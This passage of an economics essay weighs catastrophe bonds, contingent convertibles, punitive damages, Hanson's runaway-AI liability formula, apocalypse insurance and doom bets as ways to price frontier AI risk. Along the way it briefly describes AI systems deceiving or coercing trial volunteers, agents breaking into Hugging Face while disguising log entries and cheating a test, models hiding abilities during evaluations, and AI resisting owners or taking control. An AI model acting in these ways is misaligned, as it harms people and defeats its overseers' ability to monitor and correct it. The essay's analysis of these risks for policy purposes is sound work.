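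Unlike an inspection, the survey would let a developer's staff reveal that they think a model is dangerous without handing over the technical details behind that view. Trout also believes it would cost less than having the government investigate every laboratory.

But the scoring method rewards experts for honesty, and they can be honest but wrong. If they have all read the same few papers, they will share the same errors, and no later event will correct them. Trout writes that tests of the method so far are consistent with the theory, but he wants more of them. A test for a probability as small as 0.1% would be hard to design.

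Trout also recommends that the fee depend on the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. This is open to his own criticism of the old fees for nuclear plants, which depended on maximum power output and so gave operators no reason to be careful once they had built the plant. Like Friedman's formula, the fee would not reward extra testing unless survey respondents were asked about individual companies. Trout does mention individual fees, which the programme would need.

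Part of the money would return to the industry as funding for safety research, under a formula that favours projects with many backers. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $16 million in total, while a project with a single $4 million donor would receive only $4 million. Developers might then cooperate on research that would lower all their fees.

### Whether the price would reveal the risk

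A bond market could in principle replace both the scenario writers and the survey. Thousands of investors would study the developers with their own money at stake, and anyone could infer the risk from the spread. Moreira Tomei and colleagues hope insurance could do something similar, with careful pricing that might restrain speculative enthusiasm about AI. They cite owners of commercial property, who installed new roofs and made other improvements when premiums rose. Insurers knew from long experience how much damage a bad roof causes, but nobody has comparable knowledge about AI training methods.

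A spread also combines at least two unknowns, the expected loss and the multiple of it that investors are paid. A spread of 10% is consistent with an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of 5, but also with 4% and 2.5, or 1% and 10. Investors in a hurricane bond can calculate the multiple from the modelled expected loss, but a regulator looking at an AI bond would have to guess one to find the other.

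The multiple can change even when the risk does not, as happened when new money drove down the returns on catastrophe bonds after early 2023. The spread on the Tremont Re bond fell during a single sale while its expected loss stayed at 2.22%. If AI bonds became popular with investors, their spreads could fall too, and a developer might present that as proof that its models had become safer.

Ambiguity, by contrast, raises the price. An investor with a = 1 in the earlier model would charge 8.5 points if she knew that the chance of loss was 4.25%. If she knew only that it was between 0.5% and 8%, and priced the bond for the worst case, she would charge 17.3 points. Anyone who took that price as a measure of the danger would overestimate it, although it would be useful to know that investors were so uncertain.

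The fall in AI shares that would probably follow a disaster has a similar effect. Suppose an investor values a dollar at $1.50 in the months after an AI catastrophe because the rest of her portfolio has shrunk. She would treat an expected loss of 2% as if it were 3%. A hedge fund that had bet against technology shares would be richer after the catastrophe and might accept less than 2% as compensation for the same risk. The same bond could therefore have very different prices depending on which of them was the main buyer.

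Investors would also have few trades from which to infer a price. They mostly hold catastrophe bonds to maturity, and a $500 million market with five issuers might go weeks without a sale. Between sales, dealers would quote estimates, probably based on the last sale and the latest safety rating.

Developers know more about their models than investors do, which creates another problem if the cover is voluntary. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance of a disaster and another has 5%, and investors can't tell them apart. At a multiple of 4, investors would charge both 12%. The safer developer would refuse, because its own risk justifies only 4%. Investors would then realise that only the riskier developer was left and raise the price to 20%. In the Geneva Association's survey, businesses that had had serious AI incidents tended to want ordinary AI insurance more, which may be an example of this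 pattern. Compulsory bonds would keep the safer developer in the market, but investors would still need some way to recognise it.

Comparing the prices of different developers' bonds would be more informative than looking at any one price. If two developers' bonds had the same trigger, maturity and buyers, fashion, ambiguity and the link to AI shares would affect both in much the same way. A spread of 15% on one and 10% on the other would suggest that investors thought the first developer more dangerous. Reti and Weil expect investors to make such comparisons using a published safety index.

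If investors relied heavily on the index, however, bond prices would mostly repeat its ratings. Investors in AI risk bonds would depend on auditors in the same way, since the designers don't expect them to understand AI safety. Before the financial crisis, many buyers of mortgage securities relied on credit ratings, so the prices they paid reflected the rating agencies' mistakes. AI risk bond prices would add information only if some investors did their own research, and with $500 million of bonds outstanding, few could earn enough to pay for it. The prices would also leave out the risk of human extinction, since even those investors would have no reason to charge for a disaster after which nobody could spend the money.

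## Catastrophes after which no payment can help

Bonds, reserves and insurance are designed for disasters after which somebody can pay, somebody can collect, and money still buys things. After the worst AI disasters, at least one of those conditions would not hold. The table sorts disasters by what still works afterwards.

| Case | What still works | Example | What a catastrophe bond does |
|---|---|---|---|
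| Recoverable disaster | People, courts and markets | An attack on one country's hospital networks | Pays victims |
| Breakdown | Many people survive, but courts, banks or government debt fail | An engineered virus that stops most people from working | Pays late, or in money that buys little |
| Irreversible catastrophe | Nothing that money could restore | Human extinction, or AI systems taking control for good | Helps nobody |

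The judgment-proof problem arises well before a breakdown. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives an example from Gabriel Weil, the law professor who co-wrote the AI catastrophe bond proposal. If an AI system killed a million people, further deaths would make no difference to the company's finances. In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil estimated that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. That would cover about 1,000 deaths at the roughly $10 million American regulators assign to a life.

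In a breakdown, the collateral may become useless, because government debt has value only while the government can honour it and there are goods to buy. Money meant to help then has to be spent on vaccines, food and generators beforehand, because nobody may be able to make them afterwards. A liability reserve could pay for these stocks, but that money would then no longer be available to victims of smaller accidents.

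A permanent loss of human control over AI might not look like a disaster. A LessWrong commenter on Soares's *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* describes AI systems that gradually take every job and outbid people for all resources without breaking any law. Share prices might rise throughout, and bond investors would get their principal back on schedule.

### Why extinction has no price

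An investor cares about the outcomes in which she can spend her money. Suppose she has $100, government debt pays 4%, and she wants only to do as well on average as she would with government debt. She can choose among three bonds, each with a 2% chance of losing everything in a different disaster. One of these disasters is a breakdown in which government debt also loses half its value.

| The bond fails only in | What $104 of government debt is worth then | Spread she wants |
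|---|---|---|
| A recoverable disaster | $104 | 2.1 points |
| A breakdown | $52 | 1.1 points |
| Human extinction | Nothing, since nobody can spend it | 0 |

In the recoverable disaster, the investor misses out on $104 that she could have spent, so the bond has to pay her $106.12 when it doesn't fail (104 ÷ 0.98). After an extinction, government debt is as useless to her as the failed bond. A bond that fails only in an extinction therefore pays the same as government debt in every future where she is alive, and she accepts the same return on both. A developer could sell such bonds at no spread over government debt, however dangerous its models were.

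Adding extinction to a contract that also covers recoverable disasters hardly changes its price. If the chance of a recoverable disaster is 2%, an investor wants a spread of 2.1 points when extinction is impossible and 2.4 points when its chance is 10%. The spread rises because recoverable disasters make up a slightly larger share of the futures she survives. A regulator watching the spread would probably miss the increase.

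This also creates a loophole if a regulator requires $100 billion of catastrophe cover without specifying the trigger. A developer could comply by issuing bonds whose investors lose their money only if humanity goes extinct. These bonds would protect nobody and cost the developer little more than the fees.

Extinction risk might instead raise interest rates for all borrowers. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people save less if they expect either to die soon or to become much richer, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. A saver who normally wants 4%, but sees a 2% chance that nobody will be alive next year, would want 6.1% from every borrower. Hospitals would pay the increase as well as AI developers, so most of the cost would again fall on borrowers who don't develop AI.

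Chow and colleagues present new evidence that higher expected growth goes with higher real interest rates, using inflation-linked bonds from four countries and forecasts covering 89 countries. Their argument that extinction risk would also raise rates rests on standard theory and earlier research into mortality and saving. *You can't really bet on doom*, a LessWrong essay, cites other research suggesting that people who learn they are dying hardly change their spending, apart from medical costs. If so, savers might react to extinction risk much less than the theory predicts.

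Even a clear rise in interest rates would be hard to interpret, because Chow and colleagues predict that rates would rise with either a boom or approaching extinction. In Maresca's model (*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, 2025), rates also rise substantially if people expect whoever is wealthy when transformative AI arrives to control more of its labour, because they compete to build up wealth beforehand. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that "economic growth" is not a single thing, which also weakens the link between growth and rates.

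### Charging the developer while everyone is alive

Several proposals would make the developer pay for the risk of an irreversible catastrophe before one happens. They differ in what triggers the payment.

| Remedy | What happens before the developer pays | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages | A smaller accident and a successful lawsuit | The accident's victims |
| Liability for runaway AI | A smaller accident with certain warning signs | Victims, and perhaps a wider group |
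| Fee or tax on expected harm | The developer trains or releases a model | The government |
| Apocalypse insurance | The developer puts people at risk | Everyone at risk |
| Conversion of a CoCo | Measured risk passes a set level | Bondholders, or a public fund |

### Weil's punitive damages

Courts sometimes add punitive damages to a victim's compensation. Weil would use them for near misses, which are accidents small enough for the developer to pay for but that show signs they could have been far worse. His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The developer presumably thought the system was safe, and could not have been confident that it would fail in such a limited way.

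Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages, S, that a victim would receive:

**S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)**

- **N** is the expected harm too large for anyone to compensate, as a reasonable developer would have estimated it at the time of training or release.
- **CP** is the harm that this victim suffered, and **CT** is the total compensable harm that one would have expected from the system.
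- **EP** measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. **EA** is the average of that figure over all compensable injuries.

The last fraction makes punitive damages larger for accidents whose prevention would do more to reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose an agent breaks into a bank and a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a drug, and each does $1 million of harm. If halving the risk of break-ins would also halve the risk of extinction, EP is 1 for the bank. If halving the risk of dosing errors would cut the risk of extinction by only 10%, EP is 0.2 for the patient. The bank would receive five times as much in punitive damages as the patient.

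A worked example, with invented numbers, shows how large the awards can become:

1. Evaluators estimate a 1% chance that a model is able to cause a particular catastrophe, and a 1% chance that it would do so if it could. Together that is 0.01%.
2. The catastrophe would do $100 trillion of harm, so N is **$10 billion**.
3. The release also had a 1% chance of leading to a near miss with $500 million of harm, so CT is $5 million.
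4. The near miss happens. The victims' harm, CP, is $500 million, a hundred times CT. It is the only kind of accident in the example, so the last fraction is 1.
5. Punitive damages are $10 billion × 100 = **$1 trillion**.

The developer pays $1 trillion one time in a hundred, so its expected payment equals the $10 billion of expected harm. But $1 trillion is the entire value of the firm in the first section, and the firm would probably be worth less after the accident. It probably couldn't pay the full award, so the judgment-proof problem also arises for near misses.

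Weil's explanation could also support a much smaller award. He defines CT as expected harm, but then writes that estimating it means working out how much compensable harm the system has done. On that reading, CT is $500 million and the award is $10 billion, which a company like Anthropic could pay. The developer would then expect to pay only $100 million (1% of $10 billion) for a risk that costs society $10 billion. An award that a company can afford deters too little, unless near misses are very likely.

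The next table shows how the chance of a near miss changes what shareholders of the $1 trillion firm expect to lose. The expected uninsurable harm is $10 billion in every row.

| Chance of a near miss | Award needed | Most that shareholders can lose | Their average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 billion | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| 1% | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion |
| 0.5% | $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $5 billion |
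| 0.1% | $10 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 billion |
| None | No award | Nothing | Nothing |

Weil designed the formula so that a developer would gain nothing from suppressing small accidents while leaving the large risk unchanged. If the developer halves the chance of a near miss, the award doubles. This works only while the developer can pay the award. Between the second and third rows, the developer halves its expected loss without making anyone safer from the catastrophe. Weil told Filan that he worries about this failure, though he was thinking of companies that prevent every small accident.

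Valuing lives makes the sums even larger. Eight billion lives at $10 million each total $80,000 trillion, so even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected cost of $80 billion. If a near miss had a 1% chance of happening, the award for it would have to be $8 trillion to match that expected cost.

Trout objects that accidents that share causes with extinction may be hard to find, and that courts would estimate the connection case by case with little information. Trout also argues that a developer facing such an unpredictable penalty might spend its money on lawyers instead of safety. Weil replies that juries needn't be accurate as long as they are unbiased, because developers respond to the average award. But this also assumes that the developer can pay. Suppose juries award $100 billion half the time and $1.9 trillion the other half, for an average of $1 trillion. The $1 trillion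 firm would lose either $100 billion or its entire $1 trillion, for an average of $550 billion.

American law would also have to change. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said that awards of more than about nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. The ratio in the example is 2,000 to 1. Weil told Filan he doesn't expect judges to make the change. State legislatures could drop the recklessness requirement, and he thinks a statute might also ease the constitutional problem by giving companies fair warning. He was still making the case in February 2026, according to a Harvard College (2026) event listing for his talk on strict liability, insurance requirements and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

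### Hanson's liability for runaway AI

The economist Robin Hanson published a simpler formula in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for an AI system that improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control of it. Hanson is less worried about this than many people, and he wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk is high but cost little if it is low. He would make developers strictly liable, require insurance, and set damages at:

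**D = (M + H) × F^N**

H is the harm that victims suffered. M and F are numbers that lawmakers choose, with M above zero and F above one. N counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- The system was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It had a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owners monitored it negligently.
- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owners for control of itself.
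- It stole property.

In the July break-in at Hugging Face, for example, H could be the $100 million of computing power that the company's chief executive requested. If lawmakers had set M at $10 million and F at 3, and a court found four conditions (an agent, a wide range of tasks, negligent monitoring and theft), OpenAI would owe about $8.9 billion. Lawyers could argue at length about whether the agents' disguised log entries counted as intentional deception, a fifth condition that would raise the amount to $26.7 billion.

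Weil makes a similar criticism. He told Filan that the conditions often have no clear yes or no answer, that counting them equally is arbitrary, and that juries would still have a lot of discretion. His own formula is meant to reflect the expected harm directly, but its inputs are much harder to estimate. A legislature could combine the two approaches by hiring experts to design a checklist that roughly reproduces the formula's results, which Weil says would be really valuable if anyone could do it.

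Setting Hanson's M above zero is useful because the developer would owe money even if its AI system tried to escape and hurt nobody. With five conditions met, it would owe $2.43 billion. Someone other than a victim would have to collect the money, and Hanson later suggested that part of any award should go to a much more diffuse recipient than the people harmed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI is likely to kill everyone, said he could see the scheme helping if governments enforced it worldwide. A LessWrong reply with the same title, *Foom Liability*, proposes requiring the most ambitious laboratories to insure against roughly $10–100 billion of damages. That is more coverage than insurers now sell, but it would also limit what the formula could collect.

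### Fees and apocalypse insurance

A fee on expected harm can be collected without an accident. In the worked example, the developer would pay $10 billion when it released the model, whatever happened next. The average cost is the same as that of a 1% chance of a $1 trillion award, but the developer can pay the fee.

Trout's survey-priced fee can only change what happens before an existential catastrophe. It cannot serve as savings for the victims because, as Trout notes, governments too would be unable to pay damages afterward.

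Weil supports taxes on pollution but doubts that they suit AI. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, so a tax can be charged per tonne. But two AI models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so a tax on size would have the same weakness as Friedman's formula. Weil would rather wait until an accident has revealed more about the system. Waiting doesn't help if a model's first accident causes extinction. The choice therefore depends on whether regulators' advance judgments of models are less reliable than the warning that accidents provide.

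Under "apocalypse insurance", developers would pay the same kind of fee to the people at risk. Nate Soares, who favours an international halt to advanced AI development, argues that risking other people's lives without the means to pay for them is a form of theft. Ordinary insurance pays after the loss, but here nobody would be alive to collect, so he concludes that the developer must pay each person in advance. One commenter objected that something that pays in advance is not insurance.

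Another commenter on Soares's post estimated what it would cost:

- Expert forecasters put the chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 at 0.38%.
- The commenter valued the world at 20 times its yearly output, or roughly $2,000 trillion, so the expected loss is about $7.6 trillion.
- Spread over 77 equal yearly payments, that comes to **about $100 billion a year**, or roughly $12 a year for each person alive.

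The commenter called this a vast underestimate because it ignores the value of human life. At $10 million per life, the same method gives about $3.9 trillion a year, or nearly $500 per person. No AI company could pay that, so requiring it would amount to a ban.

People would also disagree about whether any payment was enough. One commenter would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but would refuse it at any price if they already had $50 million. If every person had to agree, one rich person could stop the project. A government would have to set the price for everyone, and the scheme would then differ little from a tax that returns its revenue to the public.

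Developers might also offer to pay out of future wealth. A company that planned to keep 10% of everything its AI produced could offer to keep only 9% and count the difference as its premium. In theory that share might be worth far more than $100 billion, but giving it up would cost the company nothing today, and the company's incentives would not change until the danger had passed. Soares agreed that the proposal was underspecified and said he had meant to make a point of principle.

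### Converting when measured risk rises

A CoCo could also impose the cost early, by converting when outside evaluators find that a model's risk has passed a set level. Nobody appears to have published a design for this, so the numbers below are illustrative. Suppose Anthropic had issued a $100 billion CoCo and its 13 billion shares still traded at $80 after a bad evaluation. If the bond converts at $40 a share, the company creates 2.5 billion new shares and the price falls to about $74. The old shareholders lose about $84 billion before any catastrophe, while the company is still solvent.

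Investors can price this instrument because it converts while they can still spend money. It therefore puts a price on something connected with extinction, which an extinction-only bond cannot do, but that price would reflect the chance of a bad evaluation rather than the chance of extinction itself.

The size of the penalty would also need adjusting. If the evaluators had found the 0.01% chance of $100 trillion in harm, the expected harm would be $10 billion, but the shareholders would lose more than eight times that. A bond that converted in stages as measured risk rose could bring the penalty closer to the expected harm. It would not convert, however, if the model concealed its abilities during the tests.

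### Whether small accidents come first

Weil's and Hanson's proposals both assume that smaller accidents are likely to precede an irreversible catastrophe and to share its causes. Hanson argues that runaway AI requires many things to go wrong. The system has to find an unusually large improvement, change its values, hide this from its owners, resist them and be able to kill everyone. For each scenario in which all of that happens, he thinks there are many more in which some step fails.

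That is persuasive if the steps are fairly independent. Suppose a catastrophe needs four steps, each with a 50% chance of succeeding. If they are independent, all four succeed 6.25% of the time, none succeeds 6.25% of the time, and the other 87.5% are partial failures, which are 14 times as common as catastrophes. But if a system capable of one step is always capable of the others, the result is a catastrophe half the time and nothing the other half, with no near misses. A system good enough to hide its plans may well also be good enough to resist its owners, so the steps are probably correlated, though not perfectly.

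Filan raised a similar worry with Weil, that an AI system might be either harmless or able to do something terrible and get away with it. Weil gave reasons to expect warnings. A system with narrow or short-term goals may do harm even if people will catch it. Another may attempt a takeover too early, because waiting would give its developer time to retrain it. He also pointed out that these accidents don't have to happen to influence developers, who will take care to avoid near misses if they expect them to be likely and expensive.

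Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that the indirect method would not work for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. He adds that developers might move to countries with weaker liability rules, and that government laboratories would often be immune from lawsuits.

Nobody appears to have tested the assumption with accident data. Last July's break-in offers mixed support. A smaller accident did happen, after several alerts, but it is less clear whether it shares causes with an extinction. Fixing the software server that let agents onto the internet would close one route but do little about a more capable system. Changing whatever in training led the agents to cheat on a test might reduce both risks. A court using Weil's formula would have to decide which of these precautions was relevant.

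The break-in also shows that a near miss may not lead to damages. Hugging Face did not want to sue, so a court would have had no compensation claim to add punitive damages to. Weil's scheme would need a public authority that could sue when the victim won't.

### Bets that pay the pessimist first

Some people have bet on the end of the world by paying the person who expects doom up front. That person repays more later if the world survives. The economist Garett Jones suggested this method in 2012, according to *Betting on bad futures*. The economist Bryan Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes the best-known example. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in early 2017, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI has ended the world before 1 January 2030.

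The odds are weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs than they seem, because the bet also works as a loan to him. Caplan earns about 5.5% a year after inflation if the world survives. If safe investments earn 2% after inflation, $100 would grow to about $129 by 2030, so Yudkowsky gains on average only if he thinks the chance of doom is above 35%. But if he would otherwise have to borrow at 6% after inflation, the bet is a cheap loan, and he might accept it without fearing doom.

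The optimist also has to trust the pessimist to repay, although somebody who expects the world to end has little reason to save. Caplan reports a second bet, with Greg Colbourn, in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. Colbourn also bet €10,000 with someone else. In the discussion of that bet, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn offered to go as high as $250,000 and said he could sell a rental house to cover it. The house is a form of collateral, but relying on collateral limits such bets to what pessimists own.

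The structure would not change a developer's incentives. If a company paid the public $10 billion now and got it back with market interest in 2040, provided humanity survived, it would lose nothing in any future where it still existed. The payment would be a loan, for the same reason that an extinction-only bond has no spread. Apocalypse insurance changes the developer's incentives only because the developer never gets the money back.

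### Trading on AI doom

The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who fear AI to trade on their views in ordinary markets. His Marginal Revolution post *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) replies to the writer Tom Chivers. Chivers expects AI to boost the economy enormously, with a smaller chance that it kills everyone, and sees no point in betting against the market in either case. Cowen recommends keeping ordinary investments and spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which pay out if prices fall below a set level. He thinks most bad scenarios include a period of great alarm, well before everyone dies, when the options would pay out. He suspects that worriers who refuse to buy them don't really believe things will be that bad.

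Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* calls the most extreme dangers "intrinsically unhedgeable", because whoever sold the protection would not be around to pay. For less extreme threats with little evidence behind them, it argues, buyers and sellers can't agree on a price. Markets do already price some of the milder dangers. Fears of AI-enabled hacking have helped to lift shares in the security company CrowdStrike, which more than doubled in six months and reached nearly 200 times forecast earnings. Investors could also try buying contracts that pay if regional banks default, on the theory that smaller firms are more vulnerable to hacking and fraud.

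Cowen's inference about people's real beliefs does not always hold. Suppose a put option costs $1 and pays $20 if the market crashes this year, a price that implies a 5% chance of a crash. One worrier accepts that figure but adds a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe, and she thinks half of such catastrophes would begin with a crash while the exchanges were still open. She puts the chance of a payout at 6%, so each dollar returns $1.20 on average and she should buy, as Cowen says. Another worrier has the same fears about AI but thinks the AI boom has cut the chance of an ordinary crash to 3%. She puts the chance of a payout at 4%, so each dollar returns 80 cents on average and she should not buy.

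Many worriers seem closer to the second position. The newsletter Slow Boring replies to Cowen that people worried about AI safety have mostly given its author optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. Some recommend options that pay if the market rises sharply, since they expect AI to become very powerful before it becomes disastrous. Timing is also difficult. *You can't really bet on doom* imagines someone who bets on a collapse between 2028 and 2030, loses everything in a boom, and then sees the collapse arrive in 2032.

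Cowen's advice, like Weil's and Hanson's proposals, depends on visible, survivable trouble coming before an AI catastrophe. If it does, options, lawsuits and catastrophe bonds can all respond to the early harm. If the catastrophe is sudden and irreversible, there will be no early harm to respond to. Even a well-timed put option would not make a developer more careful, because the option's seller pays.

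## Testing whether a developer would behave differently

Reserves, CoCos and catastrophe bonds can all move money to victims, but they make a developer more careful only if the extra loss, or the yearly price of avoiding it, is large enough to change its decisions.

### The $1 trillion firm with three instruments added

In the first section's example, shareholders of a $1 trillion firm expected to gain $188 billion from a project with a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of harm. Suppose a regulator makes the firm keep a $10 billion liability reserve, sell $40 billion of CoCos and sponsor a $500 million catastrophe bond, and the disaster wipes out all three. Suppose also that shareholders bear the full expected loss, either because the money is theirs or because investors charge them exactly that amount. This overstates the instruments' effect, since moving cash the firm already owns into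 a trust doesn't expose shareholders to any new loss.

- Reserve: 1% × $10 billion = $100 million
- CoCos: 1% × $40 billion = $400 million
- Catastrophe bond: 1% × $500 million = $5 million
- Total: **$505 million**

The shareholders' expected gain falls from $188 billion to about $187.5 billion, so they still go ahead. To cancel the gain, the extra loss would have to reach $18.8 trillion ($188 billion ÷ 1%), on top of the $1 trillion they already stand to lose. That is about 370 times the package and more than 60% of a year's US output, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts at $30 trillion.

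The package also barely changes the break-even point. Shareholders drop the project once the chance of disaster passes 16.7% without the package and 16.0% with it. For society as a whole, the project stops being worthwhile at about 0.2%.

A real package would cost more, because investors charge more than the expected loss. At five times the expected loss, the CoCos and the bond would cost about $2 billion a year. If a trust earns 6 percentage points less than investors expect from the business, as in the earlier example, the reserve would cost another $600 million a year. That $600 million doesn't depend on how careful the firm is, so it gives no one a reason to run another test.

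A package of this size could still matter when a decision is close. Testing that removed the risk entirely is already worth $12 billion to the shareholders, and the package would add $505 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, The Tech Portal reports, or about $184 million a day, so the package would cover less than three days of revenue. But each day of delay loses only part of that day's revenue, since customers keep paying for the older models, so the package might cover a week or two of extra testing.

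This assumes that managers care only about shareholders' profits, and some managers say they don't. On the day of Anthropic's listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). If he keeps that promise, Anthropic would drop the project without any bond. Nobody outside the company can enforce the promise, but shareholders also couldn't easily force him to break it, because the founders control the vote. Financial instruments are mainly for developers whose managers make no such promise or abandon it when a rival gets ahead.

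### Harms of three sizes

How much the instruments add depends on the size of the harm relative to the developer's worth. The first row of the table shows the yearly value of testing that halves a 1% risk, counting only the harm avoided. The second row adds a $3 billion catastrophe bond whose price follows the risk exactly, and the third adds the full package.

| Accident | Value to society | Value to the developer | With instruments |
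|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion, at a firm worth $1 trillion | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million at best |
| $8 billion, at a developer worth $5 billion | $40 million | $25 million | $40 million |
| $100 trillion, at a firm worth $1 trillion | $500 billion | $5 billion | $5.25 billion |

In the first row, the firm can pay for all the damage, so it already has the right incentive if victims can win their cases. A bond with a fixed yearly payment would weaken that incentive. Trout (2025) takes a similar view of insurance in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* He finds that insurers have much less room to improve safety where risks are small or where a product harms its own buyers, because competition for customers already pushes firms to take care. He therefore wants any compulsory cover to focus on catastrophes. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though he writes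 that it did not pay for the research.

The instruments do the most good in the second row, where the harm exceeds what the developer owns but investors could cover the difference. Two bonds the size of State Farm's $1.5 billion deal would be enough. The developer would then value testing as much as society does, provided that the price follows the risk.

For the largest developers, there may be no size of accident at which the package adds much to shareholders' exposure. Anthropic had roughly $240 billion in cash after its listing, so victims could collect in full unless an accident did more harm than that. In a $300 billion accident, the $50.5 billion package would add about a fifth to what victims could collect. But the shareholders of a $1 trillion company already stand to lose most of its value in such an accident, so the package would add only about 5% to their exposure.

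### The tower of cover for frontier catastrophes

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* outlines a "coverage tower" for catastrophes caused by frontier AI, in which private money pays the first layers of a loss and the government pays the rest. Catastrophe bonds and a mutual insurer owned by developers could supply some of the private money, and special liability rules would determine what developers owe. The tower's proportions are only illustrative, but according to the paper, private markets could absorb losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with strain. As a rule of thumb, it calls losses above $50 billion "societal-scale", and governments would be expected to provide most of the cover at that level.

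The $50.5 billion package reaches almost exactly to that line, so it is probably as much as private investors could bear, and perhaps more. Yet it moved the firm's break-even point by less than one percentage point. A larger package would need taxpayer money, which adds nothing to the developer's own loss.

The tower would also leave much of the harm uncovered. The blueprint estimates that the attacks of September 2001 cost about $150 billion in today's money, of which deaths and destroyed property account for $56 billion. Most of the rest came from frightened consumers and lost business. The blueprint also warns that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a slowdown. Courts rarely make a company pay for a recession, so even a developer that could pay every award would not face the full cost.

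The top layer can impose conditions. In return for promising to cover extreme losses, the government could demand security measures, disclosure and a yearly premium. The blueprint adds that governments could give insurers summary scores from classified tests of a model's ability to help with weapons or hacking. No private evaluator could produce these scores. A developer that could not borrow without the government's promise might accept stricter rules than its own potential loss would justify.

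### Charging by price

A developer may also respond to a price that it pays every year, whether or not a disaster occurs. Reti and Weil's AI Frontiers proposal would use a Catastrophic Risk Index to set the surcharge on each developer's bond. Independent assessors would judge the developer's safety practices and operational controls against a common standard, and an industry consortium or a standards authority would combine the results into one published index. METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI safety institute already run tests that could contribute to it.

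For investors to buy such bonds, developers would also have to publish figures on their technical and operational risks and let outside auditors in. This disclosure might matter more than the surcharge, because journalists, customers and regulators could use the information too.

Reti and Weil assume that each developer would pay about $10 million a year. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing*. At that rate, it took in $10 million every two hours and forty minutes. The top and bottom of Reti and Weil's price range for a $100 million bond differ by $4 million a year, which is about an hour of Anthropic's revenue.

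Slowing down costs far more. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's contracts for computing power from SpaceX's AI business will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which the company expects in December 2026. That is about $100 million a day, which Anthropic owes even if it pauses training to fix a safety problem.

The surcharge would have to apply to something much larger than a $100 million bond. In the first section's example, a $10 billion round of testing was worth only $6 billion to shareholders. A surcharge that ended when the firm passed the test would need to make up the $4 billion difference. On the $40 billion of CoCos, that would take 2.5 percentage points a year for four years. On the $500 million bond, the firm would have to pay investors twice their principal every year.

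A law could also forbid the release of a model until someone agrees to cover it, which would in theory give investors a veto. But the buyers of a $500 million bond can lose only $500 million of the $100 trillion. With a 1% annual chance of disaster, they would expect to lose $5 million a year and, at Reti and Weil's prices, receive $50–70 million. They would approve the project for the same reason shareholders do. A veto works only if its holder stands to lose something close to the real harm or has a legal duty to consider it.

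Penalties that are trivial for a company can be serious for its directors. David Sacks has suggested that an insurer might in some cases deny liability cover to an AI company's directors because staff had reported a safety problem under the voluntary agreement that AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026 (Hindustan Times). The directors could then have to pay for their own legal defence, which may concern them more than a $4 million surcharge. They might therefore discourage staff from reporting problems.

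### What sustainability-linked bonds suggest

Companies have already sold many bonds whose interest depends on an audited target. The issuer of a sustainability-linked bond might promise to cut its carbon emissions by a certain date, and to pay investors more interest if it fails. The usual penalty is a quarter of a percentage point.

Enel, an Italian energy company, sold the first well-known sustainability-linked bond in 2019. It missed a 2023 target, emitting about 160 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour instead of the promised 148. Enel blamed the Italian government, which had told power companies to burn more coal during the gas crisis. The penalty applied to roughly €10 billion of bonds, so it cost about €25 million a year, or 0.03% of Enel's revenue. Anthropic's $10 million would be almost exactly the same share of its revenue.

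The contract worked as written, and investors received their extra interest. The case can't show whether a bigger penalty would have cut emissions, because Enel was partly following orders. It does suggest that a company will accept a penalty of this size when it has a more pressing concern, as a frontier developer racing its rivals usually does.

Research on the wider market for sustainability-linked bonds is not encouraging either. Kölbel and Lambillon (2022) compared these bonds with similar ordinary ones and found that some issuers saved more from a lower starting interest rate than they could lose in penalties. The paper calls this a "free lunch". Ul Haq and Doumbia (2022), at the World Bank, examined two ways that issuers can shrink the penalty: setting the target date close to the end of the bond's life, so that they pay the higher rate only briefly, or keeping the right to repay the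 bond early.

If a four-year bond required only one audit, near the end of its term, a frontier developer could release several models before anyone checked. If the audit went badly, the developer could repay the investors early and borrow elsewhere. An AI bond would therefore need an audit before each major release, and a rule that the developer still owes the surcharge if it repays early. The regulator should also compare the largest possible penalty with any discount the developer got for selling a "safe AI" bond.

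### Auditors whom the developer pays

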